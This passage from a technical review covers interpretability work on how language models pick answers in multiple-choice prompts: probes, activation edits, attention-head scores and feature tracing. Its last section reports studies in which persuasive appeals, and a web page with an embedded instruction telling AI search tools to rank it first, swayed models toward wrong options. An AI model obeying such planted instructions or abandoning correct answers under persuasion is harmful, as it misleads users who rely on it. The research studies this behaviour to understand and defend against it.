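There are signs that models carry such information forward. Wong and colleagues also plotted the principal components of the vectors at the labels of 200 ARC-Easy questions. This method doesn't use the right answers, but they still saw hints of a separation between the labels of correct and incorrect options, for example in layer 20 of Qwen and layer 12 of Llama. A real separation there would have to come from the earlier options. A running winner could explain it, but a simple record that a correct option has already appeared would explain it equally well.

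Reporting the probe's accuracy separately at each boundary would help, because an average over all four hides any change along the list. If the model judges each option only on its own, accuracy should be about the same at A and D, but if it also carries earlier judgments forward, accuracy should rise from A to D. A rise wouldn't prove that the model compares the options, because elimination alone would produce it.

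### Reading a winner out of four separate scores

The four-way probe found the winner just after the list, and Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has already selected an option in terms of its content. But the probe itself compares four numbers and takes the largest, so it could find a winner where the model has only stored four separate scores. Suppose the vector after option D contains a copy of each option's verdict along a direction of its own:

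$$r = s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + s_3 d_3 + s_4 d_4 .$$

If the directions are perpendicular and have length one, a probe with $w_k = d_k$ recovers each option's score $s_k$ exactly and outputs the option with the highest score. In this case the probe compares the scores, and the model may not do so until later, if at all.

To tell the two cases apart, researchers could train another probe at the same position to predict the strongest wrong option. The probe would find that option as easily as the winner if the vector stored all four scores, but could not find it if the vector stored only the winner's place. Researchers would need a separate measure of which wrong option was strongest, such as how often the model picks each one when the correct option is missing.

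### Editing one number at each option boundary

To find out whether the model uses the verdicts, Wong and colleagues ran an original prompt and an altered version of it. They then changed the vectors in the altered run along a single direction, the probe's weight vector $w$ scaled to length one:

$$r' = r_{\text{altered}} + \big(w \cdot r_{\text{original}} - w \cdot r_{\text{altered}}\big)\, w .$$

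After the edit, the probe reads the same value as in the original run, and everything perpendicular to $w$ stays as it was.

They measured the result as faithfulness, the share of the difference between the two runs that the edit restores:

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{edited}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{altered}}},$$

where $m$ is how strongly a run favours the label that was the answer in the original prompt. A score of 0 means that the edit had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. A score above 1 means that it overshot, and a negative score means that it pushed the model the other way.

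The researchers altered the prompts either by moving the labels and leaving the option texts in place, or by moving the texts and leaving the labels in place. In both cases, they had to decide which boundary in the altered prompt should receive the value from a given boundary in the original. They could match options by text, so the value after "white" went to the boundary after "white" in the altered prompt, or by label, so the value after option A went to whichever option was now A. They edited the correct option and the option it had traded places with. The table gives the faithfulness of these edits and, for comparison, of swapping the whole vector at the same positions.

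| Model and change | One direction, matched by label | One direction, matched by text | Whole vector, matched by label | Whole vector, matched by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, labels moved | 0.870 | −0.01 | 0.937 | 1.02 |
| Llama, texts moved | 0.747 | −0.281 | 0.178 | 0.702 |
| Qwen, labels moved | 0.450 | 0.047 | 0.717 | 0.760 |
| Qwen, texts moved | 0.380 | −0.003 | 0.910 | 0.713 |

The edits along one direction worked only when the researchers matched options by label. They conclude that the boundary vectors contain a simple component tied to the label, perhaps one that later attention uses to link the winning option to its letter. This fits poorly with the idea that the signal is a score for the option text. If the signal after "white" were a score for that word, it should apply wherever the word appears, and matching by text should work best.

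An example largely resolves the difficulty. The original prompt lists (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black and (D) brown, and the answer is A. The altered prompt swaps the labels of white and black, so the answer is C. Suppose the boundary signal represents only whether the option's text is correct.

| Edit to the altered prompt | Verdict after "(C) white" | Verdict after "(A) black" | Expected answer |
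|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | Low | C |
| Matched by text | High | Low | C |
| Matched by label | Low | High | A |

White is correct in both prompts, so matching by text replaces one high value with another and changes nothing. Matching by label gives black the high value that white had, so the model picks black, whose letter is A, the original answer. A verdict tied purely to the option text would therefore give faithfulness near 0 when matching by text and high faithfulness when matching by label. The same holds when the texts move, so the results don't require a component tied to the label.

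Most of the numbers fit this reading, but the −0.281 for Llama does not, because an edit that changed nothing should score 0. The value along the probe's direction therefore probably depends somewhat on an option's position as well as its correctness.

On this interpretation, the label-matched edits are the study's best evidence that the model uses its verdicts. Changing one direction out of thousands to make black look correct and white incorrect moved Llama's answer most of the way to black's label. The effect was about half as large in Qwen, although swapping the whole vector still worked well there. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction may be too narrow if a model spreads its evaluation over several.

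The edits don't settle how the model compares the options, because each edit raised a wrong option's score and lowered the right option's score at the same time. Raising only the wrong option's score, in small steps, would help to distinguish a softmax over the scores from a stored record of the winning option.

### The letter in the boundary vector

The whole-vector swaps show an effect that the narrower edits can't. When Llama's labels are moved, matching options by text puts the vector from the end of "(A) white" at the end of "(C) white". White is correct and first in the list in both prompts, so the swap changes neither its verdict nor its position. The swap still moved the model's answer fully to A, with a faithfulness of 1.02.

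The model therefore seems to read an option's letter from the vector at the end of that option. If it had looked up the first option's label in the prompt, it would still have found C. This fits Bick and colleagues' pruning experiment on a related Llama model, in which the head needed to give the right letter reads the newline after the correct option. The LessWrong post also distinguishes heads that attend to the correct option's newline from heads that attend to its label.

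When the texts were moved and options were matched by label, the whole-vector swap in Llama scored only 0.178, although the edit along one direction scored 0.747. The low score is hard to explain. The suggested cause is that a vector made for "white" clashes with its new surroundings after "black", but the same clash occurs when the labels move, and the swap scored 0.937 there. In Qwen, the case that scored 0.178 in Llama gave the best result of all, so the two models may store their summaries of the options differently.

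### An early winner with little effect

Wong and colleagues then edited the winner signal. The four-way probe has four weight vectors, so they replaced everything in the space that those vectors span:

$$r' = r_{\text{altered}} + P\,\big(r_{\text{original}} - r_{\text{altered}}\big),$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto that space. Just after the last option, where the winner was already readable, the edit had almost no effect. It had almost none at the word "Answer" either. At the open bracket, the last token before the label, it suddenly took control of the answer, and faithfulness even rose above 1.

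At the end of the list, half of this test could not have given a positive result. When only the labels move, white is first in both prompts, so the edit replaces "first" with "first" and should do nothing. Only the prompts with moved texts are informative, because the correct option changes place in them. If the model relies on the early signal, the edit should change the answer on those prompts, but it had almost no effect there either.

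The researchers favour a two-stage account in which the model evaluates the options and picks a winner soon after reading them, then converts this result into a form that controls the output when it reaches the answer prefix. On this account, the early winner is a real intermediate result not yet connected to the letters. But if the later stage used the early winner as its input, changing the winner should have changed the letter.

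The probe may instead be reading a signal that the model doesn't use, perhaps a by-product of evaluating the last option. In that case, the successful edits at the option boundaries suggest that heads at the final position could read the four verdicts directly from those boundaries, as in score and softmax, and bypass the summary at the end of the list.

The winner could also be stored in several places. If the newline after option D, the word "Answer" and the colon each hold a copy, editing one leaves the others intact. Editing all the copies in a single run would test for this. If that had no effect, the final position might be recomputing the winner from the boundaries. A further run could stop it from reading them, which would force the model to use the early winner if it can.

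A probe can also rely on different directions from the model, because the directions that best reveal a property aren't always the ones through which it affects the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down a probe for true and false statements into autoencoder features. Only two of the 16 features most aligned with the probe were among the 16 to which Gemma 2 9B's answers were most sensitive. Removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed 13–27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%.

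Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, reports a more extreme gap in the Pythia models, tested at six sizes and eight points in training. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest point, but in 43 of 48 cases, pushing the model along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing it along random directions. This single-author company preprint studied older base models and other tasks, so it provides little evidence about Llama or Qwen specifically. It does show that a highly readable signal with no effect on the model's output would not be unusual.

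### Early commitment before written reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) seems at first to contradict the result on the early winner. Five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models answered two-option questions after reasoning step by step. A probe at the last token before the reasoning predicted the eventual answer, yes or no, with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. (AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing.) The letters were in random order, so the probe had to detect the answer's content. On logical deduction, where the models gained most from reasoning, the AUC was only 0.69–0.88.

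Steering along the probe's direction often reversed the answer, and more often than steering along random directions of the same length. But the researchers added the direction at every token after the prompt, including the one from which the model produces its letter, whereas Wong and colleagues changed only one position. The steering therefore shows that the direction matters somewhere between the prompt and the answer, but not that the copy stored before the reasoning has any effect by itself.

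How early an answer becomes readable also varies between models and questions. In an example from Goodfire's *reasoning theater*, a probe predicted the correct answer to a history question with high confidence before the prompt had ended, although the model then went over each option several times. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found no early answers in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, its probe recovered the final letter in 29.4% of cases, where always guessing the most common letter would give 26.7%. By the end, the figure was 91.5%. The probe saw only 64 tokens at a time, which made it weaker than those in earlier work.

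The same study points to a problem with any probe for letters, which is that it can detect the letter the model is about to write instead of the model's final answer. Just before the model first mentioned an option that it would not choose, the probe identified that option in 79.4% of cases and the final answer in only 30.3%. Part of this result is predictable because models tend to discuss the options in order, and a control with shuffled letters still reached 42.6%.

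At the open bracket in a multiple-choice prompt, the next letter is always the model's answer, so a probe there can't distinguish choosing an option from preparing to write its letter. This may be why edits to the winner signal work so well at that position. The early winner signal doesn't have this problem, because no answer letter comes next at the end of the list.

### Correct options and chosen options

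On easy questions, the model nearly always chooses the correct option, so a probe trained to find the correct option may really be finding the model's choice. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained separate probes for the correct option and the model's choice on hidden states at the end of the prompt. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on question sets that differ widely in how often the model agrees with the probe for the correct option.

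| Question set | Model's accuracy | Gain from using the probe's answer | Model and probe pick the same option |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 85.0% | +0.2 points | 98.0% |
| MMLU, science and technology | 54.7% | +0.2 points | 91.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | +19.6 points | 62.1% |
| BBQ, questions about age | 59.9% | +29.3 points | 59.2% |

Even on ARC-Challenge, which is harder than ARC-Easy, the probe and the model almost always agree. Probes trained only on ARC-Easy therefore can't show whether the hidden states at the option boundaries encode which option is correct or which one the model prefers. The MMLU result suggests they encode the model's preference, because a probe trained on the correct answers still mostly picked the model's answer when the model was wrong.

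TruthfulQA tests whether models give truthful answers, and BBQ tests for social bias. Park and colleagues conclude that, on these sets, the model encodes correct answers that it does not use. On the three sets with the least agreement, the average angle between the directions for the correct option and those for the chosen option grew from 60–80° in the middle layers to nearly 90° in the late ones, which is about the angle expected between unrelated directions.

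Some of the gain may come from the probe's training. The correct answer to about half of the BBQ questions is "undetermined", but Llama chose it in only 13–27% of cases on the two BBQ sets. A probe trained on the correct answers can learn that "undetermined" is often right without reading any knowledge about the particular question. The probe chose it in 38–51% of cases, and choosing it more often could account for much of the probe's advantage.

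A model's hidden states can also encode the right answer when its output is wrong. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" to all 1,703 questions about whether a statement was valid, while a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid cases with an AUC of 0.964. The study distinguishes two possible faults. The model's scores for "yes" and "no" might rank the cases correctly but include a constant bias towards "yes", or they might carry no information about validity because the final step, which turns hidden states into scores, reads the wrong direction.

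The same faults are possible with four options. Suppose a model's verdicts give C the best score, 1.0 ahead of A in the logits, but the model has a constant preference of 1.5 for the letter A. The model answers A, and subtracting the constant would correct the answer. If the model instead reads a direction unrelated to the verdicts, no adjustment to the letters' logits would recover the right option, although a probe at the option boundary would still identify it.

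## Attention scores as scores for the options

If an attention head at the final position attends to the end of every option, the match between its query and each option's key gives that option a score. Researchers can rank the options by these scores without training anything. The model computes the scores itself, whereas researchers train a probe's weights, so a probe may detect a direction that the model never uses.

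### One score per option from a single head

*Listening to the Wise Few* calls this the query-key score. For option $i$, whose end-of-line token is at position $t_i$, the score is

$$S(i) = q_N \cdot k_{t_i},$$

where $N$ is the final position and both vectors belong to the same head. The head's answer is the option with the highest score. The researchers take the vectors before the model applies its rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their place in the prompt. An option's distance from the end of the prompt then doesn't affect its score directly, but the highest-scoring option isn't always the one that the head attends to most.

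Select-and-copy heads pick an option by its meaning rather than its place in the list and copy information about it to the final position. Chinchilla's content gatherers resemble these heads, since they also attend to the end of the correct option. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention scores on the newline after an option and on the full stop just before that newline ranked the options best, while averaging scores over all the tokens of the option text worked poorly. Scores on the label were almost useless without solved examples, as one would expect, since the label comes before the option's text. With five examples they worked well for some heads, perhaps because these heads look up the label of an option that other heads have already selected.

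The researchers chose the head that most often ranked the correct option first on 500 of the 10,000 questions in each dataset, then tested it on the other 9,500. Every question had four real options plus "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct. The two extra options help to expose heads that don't respond to content. For example, a head that always picks the last option is right 25% of the time with only the four real options, but never when the two extra options are added.

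The table shows the percentage of questions that the model and its best attention head each answer correctly, with no solved examples in the prompt. CosmosQA tests reading comprehension, and HaluDialogue tests whether a model can pick the right reply in a conversation.

| Model (own answer / best head) | MMLU | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | HaluDialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.3 / 61.0 | 54.9 / 70.6 | 33.5 / 60.9 | 46.6 / 52.3 |
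| Llama 3 70B | 75.3 / 74.5 | 82.0 / 87.6 | 82.5 / 82.1 | 44.3 / 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.9 / 75.9 | 88.9 / 91.3 | 69.5 / 85.2 | 18.9 / 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 73.8 / 79.4 | 83.4 / 94.7 | 74.7 / 86.7 | 62.9 / 78.8 |

In most cases, one head out of several thousand did better than the whole model. The largest gain, almost 50 points for Llama 3.1 70B on HaluDialogue, is partly due to the test's design. The correct answers were evenly spread over the four real options, so always answering "A" would have scored 25%. The model scored 18.9%, so it probably often chose one of the two extra options, which a head selected for its accuracy would avoid.

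The best heads are in the middle layers, and some of them do well on every dataset. In Llama 3.1 8B, L17H24 was in the top 1% of heads on all four datasets. It appears to be the same head that Bick and colleagues' pruned model needed to give the right letter. Their pruning experiment didn't use query-key scores, so the agreement is good evidence that the scores identify a head that matters.

The researchers also set the output of all the better-than-chance heads to zero, which reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to near chance. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads. In the instruction-tuned models, the difference between the two was less clear, and removing random heads sometimes did about as much damage. Removing a head removes everything it does, including its ranking of the options, so these results don't show that the model relies on that ranking.

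### When the head is right and the label is wrong

A model can give the wrong label even though one of its heads ranks the correct option first. On HellaSwag without solved examples, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 38.8% of the time, while its best head ranked the correct option first 63.4% of the time. Something must go wrong between the head's ranking and the model's output.

Position encoding is one possible cause, because the query-key score leaves it out. But when the researchers ranked the options by the head's actual attention, accuracy was still 59.5%. The head therefore usually attends most to the correct option, and most of the loss occurs elsewhere in the model.

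A constant preference for certain letters explains most of it. The researchers corrected for this preference with PriDe, a published method that estimates it by rotating the options through the labels on a small sample of questions and then removes it from the output. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly.

| Dataset | Own answer | Own answer, letter preference removed | Best head | Own answer, five examples | Best head, five examples |
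|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.0 |
| CosmosQA | 80.6 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 86.1 | 85.4 |
| HellaSwag | 38.8 | 63.0 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 61.3 | 67.0 |

On HellaSwag, the correction raised the model's accuracy almost to the head's. The letters' logits must therefore have contained nearly as much information about the correct option as the head's scores did, plus a constant preference for some letters over others. Giving the model five solved examples had about the same effect. In this model, the head does better than the output mostly because the last step is badly calibrated, so its advantage is little evidence of knowledge that the output lacks.

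For Llama 2 7B, however, the correction lowered accuracy on MMLU without examples from 26.7% to 15.5%, about what guessing among six options would give. The model's best head scored 33.6%. Removing a constant can't help if the letters' logits contain too little information about the options.

Several heads that favour another option can also outweigh one head's correct ranking. Picking the best of 1,024 heads uses the correct answers, much as training a probe does. To avoid this, the researchers devised a measure that doesn't use the answers. It multiplies the average attention that a head gives to the ends of the options by the share of questions on which the head favours an option other than the one it favours most often. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the best heads, L16H19, scored near the top on this measure, but so did some heads that ranked the options badly. Strong attention to the options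 is evidently not enough to identify a head that selects well.

### Queries that hold a condition

The query-key score measures how well an option matches the query but not what the query contains. Sen Sharma and colleagues examined what queries contain in Llama-70B by moving them between prompts. They call the heads involved filter heads, because the query acts as a condition that each item meets or fails.

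One version of their task was multiple-choice, with a lettered list of objects followed by a question such as which one is a piece of clothing. Heads identified on plain lists also worked on this version, and transferred queries selected the intended item in at least 70% of cases. The researchers then identified 45 heads for the lettered task and prevented them from attending to anything except the first token in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0.4%, but stayed at 100% when they did the same to 45 random heads. The lettered task evidently depends on the identified heads, though a score so far below guessing suggests that the intervention disrupted more than the selection.

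The limits of the transfer help explain how the match works. The table shows how often a transferred query made the model prefer the intended item. The transfers used heads that the researchers had found with object categories.

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| Person's profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| Person's nationality | 50% |
| Word that rhymes with another | 4% |

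A query can only match a property that the keys contain. The model probably records that Clint Eastwood is an actor whenever his name appears, but it may not always record his nationality, and it seems not to record rhymes in a form these heads can use. When the researchers put an instruction to recall the people's nationalities before the list, success on nationality rose from 50% to 63%.

They also added two queries together, one for fruit and one for vehicles, and put the sum into a prompt that asked for something else. Because a dot product is linear,

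$$(q_{\text{fruit}} + q_{\text{vehicle}}) \cdot k = q_{\text{fruit}} \cdot k + q_{\text{vehicle}} \cdot k .$$

In 65% of cases, the model chose the item that was either a fruit or a vehicle. So a peach must often have had the highest total despite its low score as a vehicle. This is easier to explain if the heads use graded scores that can be added than if an item has to pass every test.

The queries also contain some information about position. When a transfer failed, the model sometimes chose the item in the same place as the answer in the original list. Averaging queries from several orderings of that list removed much of this information and raised the success rate by 7 to 10 points.

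Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested what filter heads write to the final position. They copied the heads' outputs between lettered prompts that had the same items in a different order and with different labels. This raised the logits of both the label now attached to the original answer and the label now in the original answer's place in the list. They consider the result somewhat inconclusive, partly because earlier filter heads may pass the condition on to later ones. But it agrees with *MIB*'s evidence that the model stores the answer's place in the list, and it suggests that this information reaches the final position together with information about the item itself.

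### Marking options while reading them

The prompts in all of these transfers put the question after the list. When the question comes first, as the planted-flag experiment showed, the model relies mostly on marks it makes while reading the items. Sen Sharma and colleagues compare the two methods to eager and lazy evaluation in programming, where a program computes a result either as soon as it can or only when the result is needed.

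They also tested the model without the marks by replacing the vectors of every item with vectors for the same words in a neutral text that asked no question. The new vectors contained the meaning of "peach" but no record of whether a peach was wanted. Accuracy fell from 100% to 46% when the question came first, but only to 96% when it came last, because then there were no marks to lose. Accuracy of 46% is still well above guessing on lists of this length, so the model could partly fall back on matching its query to the items' meanings.

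Gemma 2 27B shows the same division. When the researchers moved queries between prompts, the queries selected the intended item in 82% of cases if both prompts had the question last, but in only 6% if both had it first. A mechanism based on marks predicts this failure. If the query encodes little more than "find the marked item", it will find whichever item is already marked in the new prompt, and the model's choice won't change.

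When the question comes last, an option's key can contain only information the model computed before it processed the question. This is enough for "Is it a fruit?", and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 99.5% on these lists with the question first and 98.4% with it last. It may not be enough for harder questions. In *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, the base version of the same model scored 91.6% on easy science questions with the question first but 55.2% with it last. The model may record that oxygen is a gas, but not every fact about oxygen that a question could require.

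*Listening to the Wise Few* always puts the question before the options, so a high score could mean either that the query describes the answer and the option fits that description, or that the option's key marks it as correct and a general query matches that mark.

### A multiple-choice prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split a head's attention score into parts that can help to distinguish these cases. The researchers, at Anthropic, used sparse autoencoders to break down the residual stream at each layer into features. If the vector at the reading position is a sum of features $u_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the vector at the option is a sum of features $v_j$ with strengths $b_j$, the attention score before scaling is

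$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j \,(u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{bias and error terms},$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term shows how much one feature on the query side and one on the key side contribute to the score together.

This analysis was applied to a question about the year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The heads that carried the letter to the final position responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. Much of the query's contribution came from its bias, which is the same for every prompt, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in general. The tendency was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

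None of these contributions requires the query to contain "1945". The head finds the option that earlier layers have marked as correct, as Sen Sharma and colleagues would predict for a prompt with the question first. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on B, on the key side only. In two further runs, they also strengthened it on A or C. They report that these edits confirmed the mechanism. The edited range ran from each option's text to the start of the next option's text, so it included the next option's label, which may also carry the mark.

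The tracing explained less about how the mark itself arises. The mark seems to depend on features for the end of World War II in the question and on a feature for 1945 as the year of that event. Errors in the autoencoders' reconstruction hid the rest. The model could have recalled 1945 and recognised it in the list, or judged each year against the question.

Another of their prompts suggests that a model can judge a statement without recalling the answer. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku showed no clear sign of producing "yellow" and comparing it with the colour in the question. Instead, what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attended from the colour back to "banana" when the two matched, and discordance heads did so when they did not. Suppressing "yellow" and adding "red" on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped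 to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. If similar heads mark the options in a list, the model would be marking them by judging the options rather than recalling the answer. But these prompts were yes-or-no questions about one statement, and the multiple-choice example is one prompt in one model.

### Competing scores or matches to one target

The scores in this section are all graded and compete with one another in a softmax, but this would also be true if the query contained a single target answer. It is still unknown whether the query contains such a target, and whether the competition inside the head affects the label's lead in the output.

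The evidence suggests that models don't rely on a single recalled answer. When the question comes last, filter heads use a condition that works even if no item in the original list meets it. When the question comes first, the marks in Haiku and Llama-70B reduce the need for the query to describe the answer at all. Both findings come from fairly easy questions, and a model might still recall a specific fact when a question calls for one.

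The scores may also depend on the rest of the list. The best head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ranked the correct option first on 64.9% of MMLU questions, but on only 55.2% in both the original order and a shuffled one. A head that scored each option on its text alone would rank the same option first in either order. Some of the difference may arise because the researchers chose the best head again after the shuffle. The rest could come from comparison between options, or just from a bias toward certain positions in the list.

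A more direct test would edit the key of one losing option to raise its attention score, while leaving the correct option and the losing option's value vector unchanged. The head would then copy the same information from the losing option, but with more weight. The result would depend on which of two directions the edit takes.

- The first is the average difference between the keys of correct and incorrect options over many questions. Moving a losing key this way should raise its score on almost any question if the keys contain marks of correctness. It should do little if the query is looking for a particular answer.
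- The second is specific to the question. If plants take in carbon dioxide, the researcher would move the key for "oxygen" toward the key that "carbon dioxide" has in a neutral text, which contains its meaning but no mark. This should raise the score if the query describes the answer, and do little if it looks for marks.

A researcher could test whether competition between the attention scores affects the output by raising the losing option's score in small steps and measuring the winning label's lead in the logits. Measuring attention alone would not be enough, because the softmax shifts attention toward the losing option whether or not the output changes. If the lead shrank with each step, that would show that the losing option's score affects the output. If the lead stayed constant until the two scores crossed, that would suggest that a later component turns the attention weights into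 a single choice.

The edit would need to cover several heads at once, since unedited heads may compensate. On a simpler prompt that required Haiku to repeat a name, Kamath and colleagues had to edit roughly 3–10% of the heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed. Their multiple-choice edits always weakened the correct option, and Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped the keys of a matching item and an unrelated one. Neither experiment shows what happens when a losing option becomes stronger while the winner stays the same.

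## Changing the answer by redirecting attention

Arguing for a losing option can strengthen it without changing the list of options. Sun and colleagues placed persuasive passages before the options, found the attention heads through which the passages changed the model's answer, and then traced back what made those heads select a different option.

The main questions come from NQ2, a set of 489 factual questions with four options each. For each question, one wrong option is the target, and nine short appeals support it: three logical, three emotional and three based on credibility. In one question about explorers, the correct answer is Ferdinand Magellan and the target is Christopher Columbus. One appeal describes Columbus as a skilled navigator. The control prompt replaces the appeal with a sentence saying that the user has no preferred answer.

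In the prompt, the question comes first, then the appeal, then the options. The tokens of each option can therefore attend to both the question and the appeal, so an appeal can change how the model evaluates an option while it processes the list.

The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B. They answered 48–66% of the questions correctly without an appeal. Adding an appeal turned 34% of Gemma's correct answers into wrong ones, and up to 63% of OLMo's, even though the system message told the models to put accuracy before agreeing with the user.

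In a second task, the models chose the best of four web pages for a search query. In the altered version, one page ended with an instruction for AI search tools to rank it first. This imitates generative engine optimization, the practice of writing web pages so that AI search tools favour them. The instruction changed the models' choice in 31–59% of cases.

For the patching experiments, the researchers kept only questions that all four models answered correctly without an appeal, and only appeals that moved the model to the target. The model's choice also had to lead every other option by at least 10 percentage points, both with and without the appeal, because near-ties could come out differently on different hardware. These filters left 277 pairs of questions and appeals for Llama, but they also removed the close cases, where a losing option matters most.

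### One or two heads per model

The researchers ran the model on the prompt with the appeal but replaced the output of one component $c$ with its output from the control run. They then measured how much of the correct option's probability came back:

$$R(c) = \text{average of } \big[\,p_{\text{correct}}(\text{appeal, } c \text{ replaced}) - p_{\text{correct}}(\text{appeal})\,\big].$$

Most components had almost no effect, and the MLPs had much less effect than the best heads. The table gives the gain in percentage points on the factual questions. "Attention only" is a narrower test in which the researchers restored where the head attends but not the vectors it copies.

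| Model | Head | Whole output | Attention only | Next best head, whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | L17H24 | 47.28 | 42.10 | 12.00 |
| Gemma-3 12B | L29H11 | 65.72 | 56.87 | 12.46 |
| OLMo-2 7B | L18H19 | 36.42 | 27.05 | 11.42 |
| Qwen3 4B | L24H31 | 36.10 | 28.16 | 21.86 |
| Qwen3 4B | L24H29 | 28.36 | 19.93 | 21.86 |

These are the decision heads. They also ranked at or near the top in the web-page task, although another head, L28H6, came first in Gemma. In a separate run, restoring both of Qwen's decision heads at once gained 79.69 points, more than the 64-point sum of their separate gains. When researchers restore only one head, the other probably keeps pushing toward the target.

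A head numbered L17H24 also stood out in Llama 3.1 8B, both in Bick and colleagues' pruning experiment and in the query-key scores of *Listening to the Wise Few*. Each model has 1,024 heads, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. Neither study used persuasion, which suggests that persuasion acts on a head the model already uses for multiple-choice questions.

### Copying whichever option the head attends to

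A head's output can change because the head attends to different tokens or because the tokens contain different information. The attention-only test separates these causes by restoring only the head's attention pattern over the list of options, which produced 70–89% of the gain from restoring the whole output. In a later version of the test, Sun and colleagues held the head's total attention to the list constant and restored only how the head divided that attention among the list's tokens. In Llama, this still gained 51.16 points, compared with 55.42 from restoring the whole output. The appeal therefore works mainly by changing how much attention each option gets relative to the others.

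The decision heads attend mostly to the newline that ends an option. The outputs that L17H24 then writes to the final position form four clusters, one per option, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. Three directions account for 85% of the variance in these outputs. Restoring only those three directions recovered slightly more of the correct option's probability than restoring the whole output, while restoring the rest of the output had almost no effect.

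The vectors at the option tokens already form four such clusters before the head reads them. The head's value and output matrices map each cluster to the corresponding output cluster, with little mixing. The head can therefore copy an option's identity from its tokens instead of computing it. Because the labels were always A to D in order, this identity could be the option's letter, its place in the list or both.

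### One number per option

What makes the head attend to one option rather than another? If $x_q$ is the vector at the final position and $x_j$ the vector at token $j$, both as they enter the head's layer, the attention score is

$$s_j = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j ,$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices and includes the usual scaling. In principle, many directions in $x_q$ can interact with many directions in $x_j$. Sun and colleagues tested whether one direction on each side is enough. They replaced $x_q$ with its component along a direction $u_q$, and $x_j$ with its component along a direction $u_k$, each direction having length one:

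$$s_j \approx \underbrace{(u_q \cdot x_q)}_{\alpha}\;\underbrace{(u_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_k)}_{\gamma}\;\underbrace{(u_k \cdot x_j)}_{\beta_j} .$$

This is called a rank-one approximation. The factor $\gamma$ depends only on the model's weights, and $\alpha$ depends only on the final position, so both are the same for every option. Only $\beta_j$, the option-routing feature, differs between options. After the softmax, the ratio between the attention on two tokens is

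$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} = e^{\alpha\gamma(\beta_i - \beta_j)} .$$

As long as $\alpha\gamma$ is positive, the option with the largest $\beta$ gets the most attention. The query can't change the order, but it controls how much more attention the leading option gets than the others. The table shows this for the question about explorers, with invented numbers. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2 for Vasco da Gama, 1.0 for Magellan, 0.6 for Columbus and 0.1 for Marco Polo, and the appeal raises $\beta$ for Columbus to 1.4.

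| $\alpha\gamma$ | Appeal | Da Gama | Magellan | Columbus | Polo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 10 | No | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 10 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The last two rows look like a switch from one option to another, although $\beta$ changes by the same amount as in the first two. Sun and colleagues report that when an appeal succeeded, the output of L17H24 jumped from the correct option's corner of the tetrahedron to the target's, and they contrast this with a gradual loss of confidence. But a graded score would produce the same jump if the softmax were steep enough. The filter on near-ties would also tend to remove the prompts whose outputs lie between two corners.

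The researchers fitted the two directions so that the approximate scores matched the head's real scores as closely as possible. They used prompts with and without appeals, every token that the final position can attend to, and no information about the right answers. They then tested the fit on new questions. The first measure in the table is the share of the head's three most attended tokens that the approximation also ranked in its top three. The second is the gap, in percentage points, between the attention the head gave its own top token and the attention it gave the approximation's top token.

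| Head | Top three shared, factual questions | Attention lost, factual questions | Top three shared, web pages | Attention lost, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama L17H24 | 75% | 0.6 | 83% | 2.0 |
| Gemma L29H11 | 75% | 6.8 | 81% | 2.1 |
| OLMo L18H19 | 80% | 0.2 | 83% | 0.9 |
| Qwen L24H29 | 77% | 1.5 | 64% | 4.8 |
| Qwen L24H31 | 75% | 0.4 | 70% | 2.3 |

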